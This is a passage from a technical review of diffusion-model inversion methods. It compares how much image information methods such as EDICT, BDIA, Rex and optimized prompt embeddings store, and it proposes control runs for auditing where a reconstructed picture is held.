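EDICT calls the denoiser twice per step. Zhang, Lewis and Kleijn (2023), in *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation*, get an exact inverse with one call by using the sampler's own previous latent as the second array. Their method is BDIA. Let $\Delta_{t\to t-1}(z_t)$ be the change that a DDIM step would make to $z_t$, and $\Delta_{t\to t+1}(z_t)$ the change that a step of DDIM inversion would make. In its simplest form, BDIA computes

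$$z_{t-1}=z_{t+1}-\Delta_{t\to t+1}(z_t)+\Delta_{t\to t-1}(z_t).$$

Both changes depend only on $z_t$, so someone who has $z_t$ and $z_{t-1}$ can compute them and solve for $z_{t+1}$, again without any condition on the denoiser. A more general version includes a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Its inverse divides by $\gamma$, so small values amplify errors, much as a small $p$ does in EDICT.

BDIA keeps two neighbouring latents, $z_T$ and $z_{T-1}$, again 32,768 numbers in total. In ordinary generation the sampler computes $z_{T-1}$ from $z_T$ with a DDIM step, so the equivalent of the diagonal test is to discard the stored $z_{T-1}$, recompute it with that step, and measure the loss.

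*BELM* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) explains why these methods are exact. It considers samplers that compute each latent as a weighted sum of several earlier latents and the noise predictions at those latents. The inverse is exact if the formula omits the predictions at both the new latent and the earliest one, and gives the earliest one a nonzero weight. Every prediction in the formula is then made at a latent that is already known during both sampling and inversion. BDIA fits this description directly, and EDICT fits it if $x_t$, $y_t$, $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ are listed as successive members of a single sequence.

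Their own sampler, O-BELM, chooses the weights to minimize the error of each step. If the noise-to-signal ratio $r_t$ changes by the same amount $h$ at every step, it reduces to

$$\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}=\frac{z_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}}-2h\,\epsilon(z_t),$$

and moving the last term to the other side gives the inverse. This version keeps two neighbouring latents, like BDIA. A version that looks back over $n$ latents has to store $n$ of them, so the three-latent version stores 49,152 numbers.

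Wang and colleagues compared the samplers on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured reconstruction on 10,000 COCO images, where the autoencoder's own error was 0.004. They also generated 30,000 images from COCO captions and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike.

| Sampler | Reconstruction error, 10 steps | FID, 10 steps | FID, 100 steps |
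|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 0.026 | 21.44 | 18.83 |
| EDICT | 0.004 | 85.77 | 21.13 |
| BDIA | 0.004 | 23.96 | 19.21 |
| O-BELM | 0.004 | 18.19 | 18.19 |

At 10 steps, EDICT generates by far the worst images of the four methods but still reconstructs photographs as well as the autoencoder allows. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't show whether the sampler is using the model well, let alone what the model has learned.

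The errors in this table are about a quarter of those Wallace and colleagues report, although both groups describe pixels scaled from −1 to 1. Scaling pixels from 0 to 1 instead would divide the errors by exactly four, so a difference in scaling is a likely explanation. Errors from separate papers are comparable only relative to each paper's autoencoder floor.

### Rex and the order of accuracy

A sampler can be reversible and still follow the probability-flow ODE badly. Numerical analysts measure this with the local error, the error one step adds when it starts from the true solution. If the local error shrinks like $h^2$, where $h$ is the step size, halving $h$ quarters the error of each step and doubles the number of steps, so the total error roughly halves. If the local error shrinks only like $h$, the total stays roughly the same, and taking more steps need not bring the result closer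 to the true path.

In *Rex*, Blasingame and Liu (2026) put EDICT in this last category. They call it a zero-order method, following an analysis by Wang and colleagues, and consider it generally unsuitable in practice. That analysis keeps $p$ constant, but Wallace and colleagues move $p$ towards 1 when they use more steps. EDICT's FID also improves between 10 and 100 steps, so extra steps can still help. The analysis does imply that the noise pair EDICT finds may be a poor approximation to the code the ideal ODE assigns to the photograph. Any inference from the value of the noise is subject to that error, even when the reconstruction is exact.

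Rex turns a standard solver into a reversible one. It carries a second latent $\hat x$ alongside $x$. If $\Phi_h(x)$ is the change that the standard solver would make over a step of size $h$, then, leaving out the rescaling for the noise schedule, one step is

$$x_{n+1}=\zeta x_n+(1-\zeta)\,\hat x_n+\Phi_h(\hat x_n),\qquad \hat x_{n+1}=\hat x_n-\Phi_{-h}(x_{n+1}).$$

The coupling weight $\zeta$ has a similar role to $p$. Undoing a step divides the difference between the arrays by $\zeta$, which Blasingame and Liu set to 0.999 for images. Over 50 steps, this multiplies the difference by about 1.05, compared with 1,400 in EDICT. Rex keeps the accuracy of the solver it starts from and needs only one extra latent, however accurate that solver is.

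| Method | What it keeps | Numbers, SD 1.4 | Local error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | One latent | 16,384 | $h^2$ |
| EDICT | Two coupled latents | 32,768 | $h$ |
| BDIA | Two neighbouring latents | 32,768 | $h^2$ |
| O-BELM | Two neighbouring latents | 32,768 | $h^3$ |
| Rex, from a solver of order $q$ | Two coupled latents | 32,768 | $h^{q+1}$ |

Rex also has stochastic versions, which regenerate the same random noise from a seed in both directions, so the code contains two latents and the seed. Unlike CycleDiffusion's noise maps, Rex's noise doesn't depend on the photograph, so it can't hold information about it.

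To compare rounding errors, Blasingame and Liu inverted and reconstructed 100 real images in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the error in the latent. In single precision, the simplest version of Rex had the lowest error at 10, 20 and 50 steps, usually by a factor of ten or more. O-BELM's error grew with the number of steps, which Blasingame and Liu connect to its instability on a standard test equation, where errors do not decay at any fixed step size. Most of these differences would not show up in pixel errors measured through the autoencoder.

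They also tested editing, with 50 steps of inversion and 50 of generation. They inverted each photograph part of the way to noise under its original caption, then regenerated it under a new one. They could not distinguish EDICT's outputs from the originals by eye, and they left EDICT out of their comparison. Wallace and colleagues had used EDICT to change dogs' breeds and put statues in new poses, so whether it changes the picture evidently depends on settings such as how far inversion runs towards noise. When EDICT returns a near-copy of the original, the stored pair determines the picture almost regardless of the caption. The LPIPS distance from the original, which researchers often use to show that an edit preserved the scene, would then be close to zero, a perfect score.

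### A second chain that stores every step

The name of a method can be misleading about what it stores. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ERDDCI*, describe a "dual-chain" inversion that sounds like EDICT. It first runs DDIM inversion and keeps the whole chain of latents $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_T$. It then computes a second chain from the photograph, using the denoiser's predictions at the first chain's latents:

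$$\bar z_t=\frac{\bar z_{t-1}+s_t\,\epsilon(\hat z_t)}{m_t}.$$

Generation starts at $\bar z_T$ and removes the same predictions in reverse order. Since the denoiser never takes the second chain as input, the steps cancel for any network. But the sampler needs $\hat z_t$ at every step, which for 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4 means 51 stored arrays containing 835,584 numbers, as many as a set of noise maps. One of these arrays, $\hat z_1$, is the photograph's latent after a single step towards noise.

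The extra storage saves time. Dai and colleagues measured 12.7 seconds per image at 50 steps, compared with 418.7 seconds for EDICT. Doubling the number of denoiser calls can't explain a gap that large, but EDICT's double-precision arithmetic may explain some of it.

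## Optimized prompt embeddings

Some inversion methods store the image-specific numbers in the caption's embedding. An optimizer chooses these numbers, and they usually don't match any sentence a person could type, though papers often call the result a prompt. These optimized embeddings range from a twentieth of the latent's size to more than a hundred times its size.

### Textual inversion

The smallest of these codes is a single new word. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called textual inversion. A text encoder first looks up each word of a caption in a table of vectors, then turns the sequence of vectors into the embedding that the denoiser receives. Textual inversion adds one entry to the table, a vector $v$ for an invented word $S_*$.

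The user supplies three to five pictures of a subject, such as a particular mug, in different settings. For each update, the program picks pictures from the set, mixes random noise into their latents at random steps, and writes neutral captions such as "A photo of $S_*$". It then adjusts $v$ to reduce the ordinary training loss,

$$\mathbb E_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\ \bigl\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\bigl(z_t,t,c_v(y)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

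where $c_v(y)$ is the embedding of caption $y$ when $S_*$ has the vector $v$. The denoiser and the text encoder stay frozen. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 updates per subject, which took about two hours.

The original experiments used an earlier latent diffusion model, but the method also works in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a word vector has 768 numbers, or 4.7% of the latent's 16,384. The starting noise is drawn at random, so it adds at most a seed to the code.

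### Why a learned word captures a subject but not a picture

By the volume argument, one word vector can't specify an arbitrary picture when the starting noise is fixed, because the vector has only 768 dimensions, far fewer than the latent.

The training loss doesn't require an exact picture either. With a batch of four on each of two GPUs, 5,000 updates use 40,000 noisy latents. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, matching them all exactly would impose about 655 million equations on 768 numbers. The vector can't satisfy them all, so training favours information that reduces the loss on average across pictures and noise samples. The mug's colours and markings help every time, but its position on a particular table helps with only one of the pictures, so the noise and the rest of the caption mostly determine position and background.

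The results fit this account. Gal and colleagues describe their outputs as variations on a subject, so they measured similarity with CLIP instead of comparing pixels. They generated 64 images per subject and found them about as similar to the training pictures as randomly chosen training pictures were. They warn that CLIP is not very sensitive to shape, and that the method can capture a subject's general character but miss its precise shape.

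A single vector reproduced subjects about as well as two or three, and the images matched new captions much better. More generally, vectors far from those of real words could reproduce the subject more closely, but new captions then had less effect on the image.

Another variant gave each training picture its own extra word, intended to absorb details such as the background. An auditor should count such a word separately, because its vector is fitted to only one picture.

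### Larger prompt codes

A method can skip the word table and optimize the text encoder's whole output. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 that gives 59,136 free numbers, 3.6 times the size of the latent, so the volume argument no longer rules out an exact copy. Some methods use a separate embedding for each sampling step or each layer of the network.

*Prompt Tuning Inversion for Text-Driven Image Editing Using Diffusion Models* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2023) optimizes a separate prompt embedding for each step. The algorithm follows null-text optimization, except that it tunes the caption's embedding instead of the null embedding and runs the initial DDIM inversion without a caption. The schedule has 50 steps, but inversion stops 80% of the way to noise, so the photograph's code consists of 40 embeddings (2,365,440 numbers) and a starting latent. Under Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the photograph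 is still present in that latent at about 19% of its full strength.

On 128 COCO images, optimizing the caption's embedding reached a PSNR of 25.71 dB, compared with 24.45 dB for null-text optimization and 26.22 dB for the autoencoder alone. Both optimization methods made five updates per step. With a learning rate ten times higher, they reached 25.97 and 25.91 dB, so they differed mostly in how fast they converged. Guidance multiplies the prediction from the caption's embedding by $w=7.5$ and the prediction from the null embedding by $1-w=-6.5$. The first factor is slightly larger in magnitude, which may explain a little of the speed. Unlike the null embedding, the caption's embedding still has an effect at $w=1$.

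Dong and colleagues say that the embedding learns the contents of the image, but the pivots require much less than that. To return from $z^*_t$ to $z^*_{t-1}$, the captioned prediction has to equal

$$\epsilon_\theta(z^*_t,t,\varnothing)+\frac{\epsilon_\theta(z^*_{t-1},t,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(z^*_t,t,\varnothing)}{w}.$$

The embedding of the empty caption supplies the first term exactly, so, as in null-text optimization, only the fraction and any drift from earlier steps need tuned numbers. Using that embedding alone, which amounts to sampling without guidance, gave 21.36 dB in their tests, versus 13.64 dB for plain DDIM inversion followed by guided sampling. Cancelling guidance therefore adds 7.7 dB, and the 2.4 million tuned numbers add another 4.4 dB.

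Other methods use separate embeddings for different parts of the network. Text enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute a query for each image position and a key and a value for each text position. For each query, the layer averages the values, weighted by how well the query matches each key, and adds the result to the image features. *StyleDiffusion* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2023) computes the keys from the real caption and optimizes only the embedding used to compute the values. In the paper's tests, swapping the values between two prompts swapped the content of the generated images but kept much of their structure.

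They don't adjust this embedding directly. At each of 30 steps, a small network computes it from features that CLIP extracts from the photograph, and the optimizer trains that network. There are two ways to count the code:

- Storing the 30 resulting embeddings takes 1,774,080 numbers, 108 times the size of the latent.
- Storing the networks takes about 27,000 weights for each step, going by the published layer sizes, plus 151,296 numbers for the photograph's features. That is about 970,000 numbers, or 59 times the latent.

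The smaller count is the fairer one, provided that it includes the features, because the program can't compute them without the photograph.

On 100 images, Li and colleagues report a PSNR of 31.5 dB, compared with 31.3 dB for null-text optimization. They don't report the autoencoder's own score, which is the upper limit, so readers can't tell how close either method came to it. They also tried optimizing the value embedding directly, which meant 59,136 free parameters per step instead of about 27,000. In the example they show, this version did not completely reconstruct a dog's face. The version with fewer parameters did better, perhaps because the photograph's features gave it a better starting point.

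*P+* (2023) allows each cross-attention layer to receive a different prompt. In its first experiment, giving "green lizard" to the low-resolution layers and "red cube" to the high-resolution layers produced a red lizard. Swapping the prompts produced a green cube. The low-resolution layers had determined the subject, and the high-resolution layers had determined its appearance. *P+* then applies textual inversion to these per-layer prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so one word vector for each would take 12,288 numbers.

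| Optimized part of the code, SD 1.4 | Numbers | ÷ latent values |
|---|---|---|
| One word vector | 768 | 0.05 |
| One word vector per layer | 12,288 | 0.75 |
| One full prompt embedding | 59,136 | 3.6 |
| One full prompt embedding per layer | 946,176 | 58 |
| *StyleDiffusion*, networks and image features | about 970,000 | 59 |
| Prompt tuning inversion, 40 embeddings | 2,365,440 | 144 |

A starting latent found by inversion adds 1 to the ratio, and that latent can encode the whole image even when only one word's embedding is optimized.

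### Random noise and pivots

Two variants in the null-text paper show why the number of free parameters isn't enough to predict the result. Both optimize the caption's full embedding instead of the null embedding.

In one experiment, Mokady and colleagues used the textual inversion loss on a single photograph, with new random noise for every update. This converged much more slowly than null-text optimization and gave poor reconstructions. In the other, they optimized the caption's embedding around the pivot trajectory, and the reconstructions were about as good as those from null-text optimization.

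The paper describes the pivot variant only as similar to its main method, which runs a separate optimization at each step. The variant therefore probably used 50 embeddings, but the paper doesn't give the number. If it did, the two variants differ in the number of free parameters as well as in the number of equations. The shared null embedding is a useful intermediate case because it has only 59,136 numbers but follows a single pivot trajectory.

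| Optimized embedding | Noise | Free numbers | Equations | Numbers per equation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the caption | New for each of 1,000 updates | 59,136 | 16,384,000 | 0.004 | Poor |
| One null embedding, shared by all steps | One pivot trajectory | 59,136 | 819,200 | 0.07 | Accurate after 7,500 updates |
| Probably 50 for the caption | One pivot trajectory | 2,956,800 | 819,200 | 3.6 | About as good as null-text |

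The first two rows have the same number of free parameters but very different results. The comparison is imperfect because one row tunes the caption embedding and the other the null embedding, and the random-noise run might have improved with 7,500 updates. Still, it suggests that the number of equations an embedding must satisfy at once matters as much as the number of entries it has. An auditor who reads that a method "optimizes the prompt embedding" needs to know how many noise arrays the embedding was optimized for.

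In the random-noise variant, every equation has the same photograph as its target. An embedding that made the denoiser predict that photograph from any noise would satisfy them all. Finding one would be striking, because the embedding would specify the picture whatever the starting noise. When optimized around a pivot, the embedding only has to keep the sampler on a path that already leads to the photograph.

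The pivot variant reconstructed well but edited badly. Mokady and colleagues examined its attention maps for a photograph of goats in a desert. With null-text optimization, the map for "goats" stayed close to the animals. With the optimized caption, it spread out, and changing "desert" to "forest" or "snow" distorted the goats' heads. They observed that the optimizer often concentrated visual information in one or a few tokens. A token that began as an ordinary word may therefore encode details of the whole scene, so an auditor can no longer tell from the word what the token contributes.

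### The exceptional prompt

A prompt with no content can also improve reconstruction. *TF-ICON* (Lu, Liu and Kong, 2023) uses an "exceptional prompt", which has the same token at every position and no position information. An empty caption differs because it still contains special tokens that mark the start, the end and the padding.

Since every position holds the same token, all 77 rows of the embedding are identical, and so are all the keys and values in a cross-attention layer. Every query then matches every key equally well. The layer gives each text position a weight of 1/77, and the average is the common value $v$:

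$$\sum_{j=1}^{77}\frac{1}{77}\,v=v .$$

The layer therefore adds the same vector at every position in the image, so the prompt can't direct different content to different places.

Lu and colleagues inverted and reconstructed 5,000 COCO images and 3,000 ImageNet images with Stable Diffusion, using a second-order solver. The table gives the mean absolute error for both datasets and the LPIPS distance for COCO only.

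| Prompt | COCO error | COCO LPIPS | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, with guidance | 0.150 | 0.458 | 0.132 |
| Caption, without guidance | 0.122 | 0.359 | 0.109 |
| Empty caption | 0.120 | 0.363 | 0.114 |
| Exceptional prompt | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Autoencoder alone | 0.030 | 0.069 | 0.032 |

The choice of token made almost no difference. Across 100 randomly chosen tokens, tested on 150 images, the mean error was 0.0323 and its standard deviation was less than 0.0001. A user can keep one token for all images, so everything specific to a particular photograph is in the starting noise.

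A meaningless prompt, of a kind absent from the model's training data, nearly reached the autoencoder's limit, while accurate captions had about four times that prompt's error on COCO. This suggests that fidelity doesn't measure how well the model connects a caption with a picture. In the random-caption test of null-text optimization, the tuned embeddings could have made up for a wrong caption, but here nothing was tuned.

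Lu and colleagues suggest that varied text disrupts the inversion by pushing different parts of the image in different directions. That is plausible, but the gap they report is surprisingly large. An absolute error four times the autoencoder's corresponds to a squared error of very roughly 16 times, whereas Wallace and colleagues found a factor of only two for captionless DDIM inversion at 50 steps. The solver or the number of steps may have inflated the error for ordinary prompts. The size of the gap doesn't affect the argument about captions, because the exceptional prompt gives accurate reconstructions without describing the image.

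Single examples can be misleading here, because someone who favours one explanation could pick an image that supports it. Of the three ordinary settings, the empty caption gave the best reconstruction for one image that Lu and colleagues show, the unguided caption for another, and the guided caption for a third.

### When an optimized embedding is better evidence

An optimized embedding is stronger evidence about the model when it is much smaller than the latent and still produces the subject with new noise and new captions. If the subject appears with new noise, it did not come from the starting latent. New captions test whether the model can use the vector like a word, which it could not do if the vector only stored a copy of a picture.

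Textual inversion often passes both tests. Gal and colleagues generated images of learned subjects on a beach, learned subjects as oil paintings, and a learned bowl with food in it. The training pictures showed what the bowl looked like, but much of how a bowl holds food had to come from the model's earlier training. However, although the model could combine two learned subjects in one image, it failed to place them side by side when prompted.

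Gal and colleagues found that learned words captured the subjects better than human descriptions of up to 30 words. They also generated images from the same captions without the learned word, to see how well the captions alone would score. Another useful comparison is with the ordinary word from which the optimization started, such as "cat", because the model can draw a cat without any learned vector.

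Selecting which images to show also affects what they reveal about the model. For most of the pictures in their paper, Gal and colleagues generated 16 candidates and chose the best by hand, but they averaged their CLIP scores over 64 images per prompt. An auditor should fix the seeds and captions before looking at any outputs and report every result.

A learned vector can hold a fairly detailed description of a subject, since its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes in half precision, about as much as 250 words of English. Gal and colleagues designed the method for personal objects, such as a user's own toy, that need not be in the training data. Even a clear success therefore shows only that the model can generate such a subject when an optimizer supplies the description, not that the subject was in the training data or that an erased concept is still in the weights.

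## Control runs that show where the image is stored

A code's size limits how much of a picture it can hold. To find out which part holds the picture, an auditor changes one thing, runs the method again and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. The random-caption test of null-text optimization was a control run for the caption. The controls below change the target, the denoiser or the auxiliary parameters.

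### Changing the target

A control run tests whether the method would reproduce any picture, including one the model can't have learned. The auditor inverts the picture at issue and a control target with the same caption setting, number of steps, optimizer and stopping rule. If the method reconstructs both equally well, its success on the picture at issue is no evidence that the model learned that picture's content. If it reconstructs the control much worse, the trained network probably helped with the picture at issue, though perhaps only because it learned what photographs generally look like.

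The closer the control is to the real target, the more specific the conclusion can be. A method may do worse on shuffled pixels than on a photograph merely because neighbouring pixels no longer have similar values. A photograph from another domain is a closer match. For a claim about one painter's style, the control might be paintings with similar amounts of detail by someone whose work first appeared after training ended.

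Scrambled targets complicate the test because the autoencoder also learned from natural images and can fail before the denoiser is involved. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes a mild case with an autoencoder other than Stable Diffusion's. The decoder, trained on ImageNet photographs, kept the layout of frames from a simulated robot task but shifted their colours. Shuffled pixels should be much harder to reconstruct, since Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can compress a photograph 48-fold only because neighbouring pixels are related. The pixel error on a shuffled picture would therefore be large even if the inversion recovered the latent perfectly.

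The auditor should score scrambled targets in the latent instead, by encoding each target once and comparing the regenerated latent with the encoded one. The auditor can also skip the encoder and shuffle the 4,096 positions of the photograph's own latent, keeping each position's four numbers together. The shuffled latent has the same mean and variance as the original but no layout.

### Scoring the difference

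Let $z_0$ be the target latent and $\hat z_0$ the regenerated one. Fidelity in decibels, and the score, are

$$F=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert z_0\rVert^2}{\lVert \hat z_0-z_0\rVert^2},\qquad S=F_{\text{real}}-F_{\text{control}}.$$

Shuffling positions leaves $\lVert z_0\rVert$ unchanged, so a score of 10 dB against a shuffled latent means the control's squared error is ten times the photograph's.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two methods invert a photograph and a version of it with shuffled pixels.

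| Invented figures, in dB | Photograph | Shuffled picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone, pixels | 27.0 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| Method A, pixels | 26.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Method A, latent | 30.0 | 29.4 | 0.6 |
| Method B, pixels | 26.4 | 11.0 | 15.4 |
| Method B, latent | 29.5 | 12.0 | 17.5 |

The latent scores show that Method A reproduces static almost as well as the photograph, and that its pixel score came from the autoencoder. Method B, however, depends on the target being a photograph. Judged by pixels, both methods appear to depend heavily on what the model learned, and the two photographs alone give no reason to treat them differently.

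A score near zero is meaningful only if $F$ is high on the real target, since a method that fails on everything also scores zero. Exact methods need a cap on $F$. If the squared errors on the photograph and the control are $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ of the signal, the uncapped score is 20 dB, entirely because of rounding error. Capping $F$ at the level where the decoded picture stops changing gives the correct score of zero.

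The subtraction has a precedent in research on language models. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe had found the property in the activations or had learned the task itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random labels.

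| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Random-label accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize random labels nearly as well. Cutting it to 10 units lowered its real-task accuracy by only a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. An auditor can similarly shrink an inversion method's code, for instance by sharing one embedding across all steps, and check whether fidelity falls faster on the control than on the photograph.

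*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes, but the measure has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the random task for every word it has seen. Stored noise maps similarly reproduce a scrambled target by recording it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialized model instead of a trained one, which means control accuracy depended on the model as well as the probe. Fidelity on a scrambled target likewise depends on the code and the denoiser, so the auditor also needs to vary the denoiser.

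### Changing the denoiser

This control tests whether the trained weights contributed anything. The auditor keeps the target and replaces the denoiser with one of the same architecture that has random weights, or with one trained on unrelated pictures. The replacement must perform both the inversion and the regeneration. Since the target stays the same, a difference in the results can't be due to one picture being easier than another.

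If the untrained network also returns the picture, the code and the sampler can reproduce it without any learning. A failure is harder to interpret, because an untrained network's predictions might change erratically between neighbouring latents, which would spoil DDIM inversion whether or not the trained network had learned the picture's content. After a failure, a network trained on unrelated pictures is the better comparison, because its predictions are probably about as smooth as the original's.

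The result also depends on how the auditor initializes the untrained network. Some implementations set the last layer of a new denoiser to zero, so it outputs zero for every input. Plain DDIM inversion is exact for such a denoiser, so the untrained network would reconstruct images more accurately than the trained one. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer avoids this and keeps the weights at realistic sizes.

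### Exchanging auxiliary parameters

When a code consists of starting noise and auxiliary parameters, the auditor can test which of them holds the picture by swapping them between two images. The auditor inverts two clearly different photographs, A and B, with the same caption, then regenerates one image from A's noise with B's auxiliary parameters and another from B's noise with A's. If an output resembles one of the photographs, the part taken from that photograph holds most of the picture. If it resembles neither, the picture depends on the exact combination, and the test can't assign it to one part.

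The one-number sampler used earlier for noise maps, with mean $0.9z$ and $\sigma=0.5$, shows how this works. Image A is 5, with starting value −1 and maps 5.8 and 6.4. Let image B be −3, with starting value 2 and maps −1.6 and −7.8. A's starting value with B's maps gives

$$0.9(-1)+0.5(-1.6)=-1.7,\qquad 0.9(-1.7)+0.5(-7.8)=-5.43 .$$

The result is 2.43 from B and 10.43 from A. The opposite exchange gives 7.43, which is 2.43 from A. Both outputs are close to the image that supplied their maps, so in this sampler the maps store most of the image.

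With real photographs, the auditor should first measure how similar A and B are, because even two unrelated pictures have some PSNR between them. If the inversion stopped short of pure noise, as edit-friendly inversion does by default, the starting latent will make the output look more like the picture it was inverted from.

### Removing auxiliary parameters

The auditor can also keep the starting noise and replace the auxiliary parameters with values that contain nothing specific to the picture. If the reconstruction gets only slightly worse, the starting noise is a sufficient and shorter code, and any claim can be based on it instead. If the reconstruction gets much worse, it depended on the original parameters, but they may have been correcting the sampler's errors rather than storing the picture.

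In control runs on null-text optimization, the drop in reconstruction quality depends heavily on what replaces the tuned embeddings. In tests by Miyake and colleagues, the drop was 12 dB with the empty caption's embedding but only 2.7 dB with the caption's own embedding, which cancels guidance. Most of the 12 dB therefore came from turning guidance back on, so it doesn't prove that the tuned embeddings held the photograph.

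The replacement should therefore serve the same function as the removed numbers as closely as possible. For noise maps, the replacement should be fresh random draws with the same variance as the stored maps, not zeros, with results averaged over several runs. For EDICT, the diagonal test copies one array over the other. *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction* (2026) optimizes a latent-sized vector at every inversion step to align inversion with generation. If generation needs these vectors, an auditor can swap them between images and remove them in the same way.

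### What algebra settles in advance

For several methods, we can derive the outcomes of some of these runs beforehand. In the table, "exact" means exact given exact arithmetic and a deterministic denoiser.

| Method | Scrambled target | Untrained denoiser | Parameters exchanged | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion, starting noise only | Measure | Measure; proved exact if the output is always zero | None to exchange | None to remove |
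| Null-text optimization, $w=7.5$ | Measure | Measure | Measure | Proved equal to guided DDIM sampling; measure the loss |
| Null-text optimization, $w=1$ | Measure | Measure | Proved: no change | Proved: no change |
| Noise maps, all stored | Proved exact | Proved exact | Measure | Measure |
| Stored differences | Proved exact | Proved exact | Measure | Proved equal to guided DDIM sampling; measure the loss |
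| EDICT, BDIA | Proved exact | Proved exact | Measure | Measure |
| Prompt embeddings tuned around a pivot | Measure | Measure | Measure | Measure |
| One learned word, fixed noise | Proved almost never exact; measure how close | Proved almost never exact; measure how close | Measure | Measure |

For the methods marked "proved exact", the score is known to be zero without running the control. Only the results of the exchange and removal tests, which show how the picture is divided among the parts of the code, are uncertain for these methods. For null-text optimization and tuned prompts, all four controls can be informative.

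### A dog model that reconstructs galaxies

In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the out-of-domain control on about a thousand images, although they intended it as a study of generalization. Their model, trained only on dog faces, generates 256×256 images directly in pixels. They inverted images from other domains with the deterministic DDIM process and regenerated them. The code was only the starting noise, which has as many numbers as the image has pixel values (196,608), so neither auxiliary parameters nor an autoencoder could affect the result.

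They also trained a linear classifier on 70% of the inverted codes to tell each domain's codes from those of dogs, then tested it on the rest.

| Images | Mean absolute error | Accuracy in separating codes from dogs' |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 | – |
| Human faces | 0.073 | 0.97 |
| Churches | 0.074 | 0.99 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 0.99 |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 1.00 |
| Simulated interstellar dust | 0.077 | 1.00 |

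With dogs as the real target, the difference in error is zero for human faces and never exceeds 0.006 in either direction. The model reconstructed galaxies better than the dogs it had trained on, probably because much of a galaxy picture is dark sky.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a single domain already has "sufficient representation ability" for arbitrary images. But the pictures may instead have been stored in the starting noise. An ideal deterministic sampler has a starting noise for every picture, whatever its network has learned, so a reasonably accurate solver should produce near-equal errors across domains.

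Several of the paper's own observations fit better with the rival explanation that the image is stored in the code. The network produced dogs from fresh Gaussian noise. When sampling started from the code of a human face, making the sampler increasingly random gradually turned the output into a dog. This works much like a removal test, because each new random draw dilutes the information stored in the code and leaves more of the picture to the network. The inverted codes also kept faint visible traces of the original pictures.

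Other work has found similar traces. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the noise that ReNoise recovered from generated faces showed the outline of the head. *SSI-DM* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.13 between neighbouring entries of DDIM-inverted noise, compared with 0.05 for Gaussian draws. Such traces show that inversion hadn't turned the picture into ordinary noise. They don't show whether the noise holds the whole picture, because the rest could be in the noise in a less visible form or come from the network.

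Zhu and colleagues also generated new pictures from unseen domains without changing the weights, which supports their reading. They took the code of one real picture, moved it part of the way towards a random draw from a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 such codes, and ran the sampler. This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction because nobody had stored the resulting picture. But 1,000 codes from the new domain supply a lot of information, and each new picture starts close to one of them.

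The high classification accuracy is ambiguous. A model that had learned dogs well should assign unusual codes to everything else, which would make the codes separable. But a denoiser that always outputs zero would give scaled copies of the pictures, and a classifier can separate dogs from churches in those too. Zhu and colleagues observed that domains that look more like dogs were harder to separate, but either account would explain this. The classifier is a probe, and Hewitt and Liang argued, for language, that a probe's accuracy needs a baseline. Here, the baseline would be the same classifier's accuracy on the original pixels and on codes from an untrained denoiser.

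They also report that the average codes of different domains lie 26 to 61 units from the dogs' average, and compare this with a theoretical threshold of about 21 for separating two Gaussians. If each average covers 1,000 codes, then two sets drawn from the same standard Gaussian would have averages about

$$\sqrt{2\times196{,}608/1{,}000}\approx19.8$$

units apart by chance. The 26.0 for bedrooms is not far above that, so the classifier's accuracy on held-out codes is better evidence of separation.

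### Face models on sketches and photographs

In *Understanding the Generalization of Pretrained Diffusion Models on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Ramachandran, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2024) compared diffusion models with GANs on the same question. They used three diffusion models trained on faces to invert ImageNet photographs, sketches of ImageNet subjects, simple geometric shapes, and quick drawings. SPHInX, the strongest GAN method in the comparison, also used a face model.

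| PSNR (dB) | Photographs | Sketches | Shapes | Quick drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder | 32.14 | 31.77 | 32.09 | 32.04 |
| D2C | 31.68 | 30.82 | 32.03 | 31.86 |
| Latent diffusion model | 31.84 | 30.96 | 31.67 | 32.01 |
| SPHInX | 27.63 | 21.79 | 27.69 | 23.06 |

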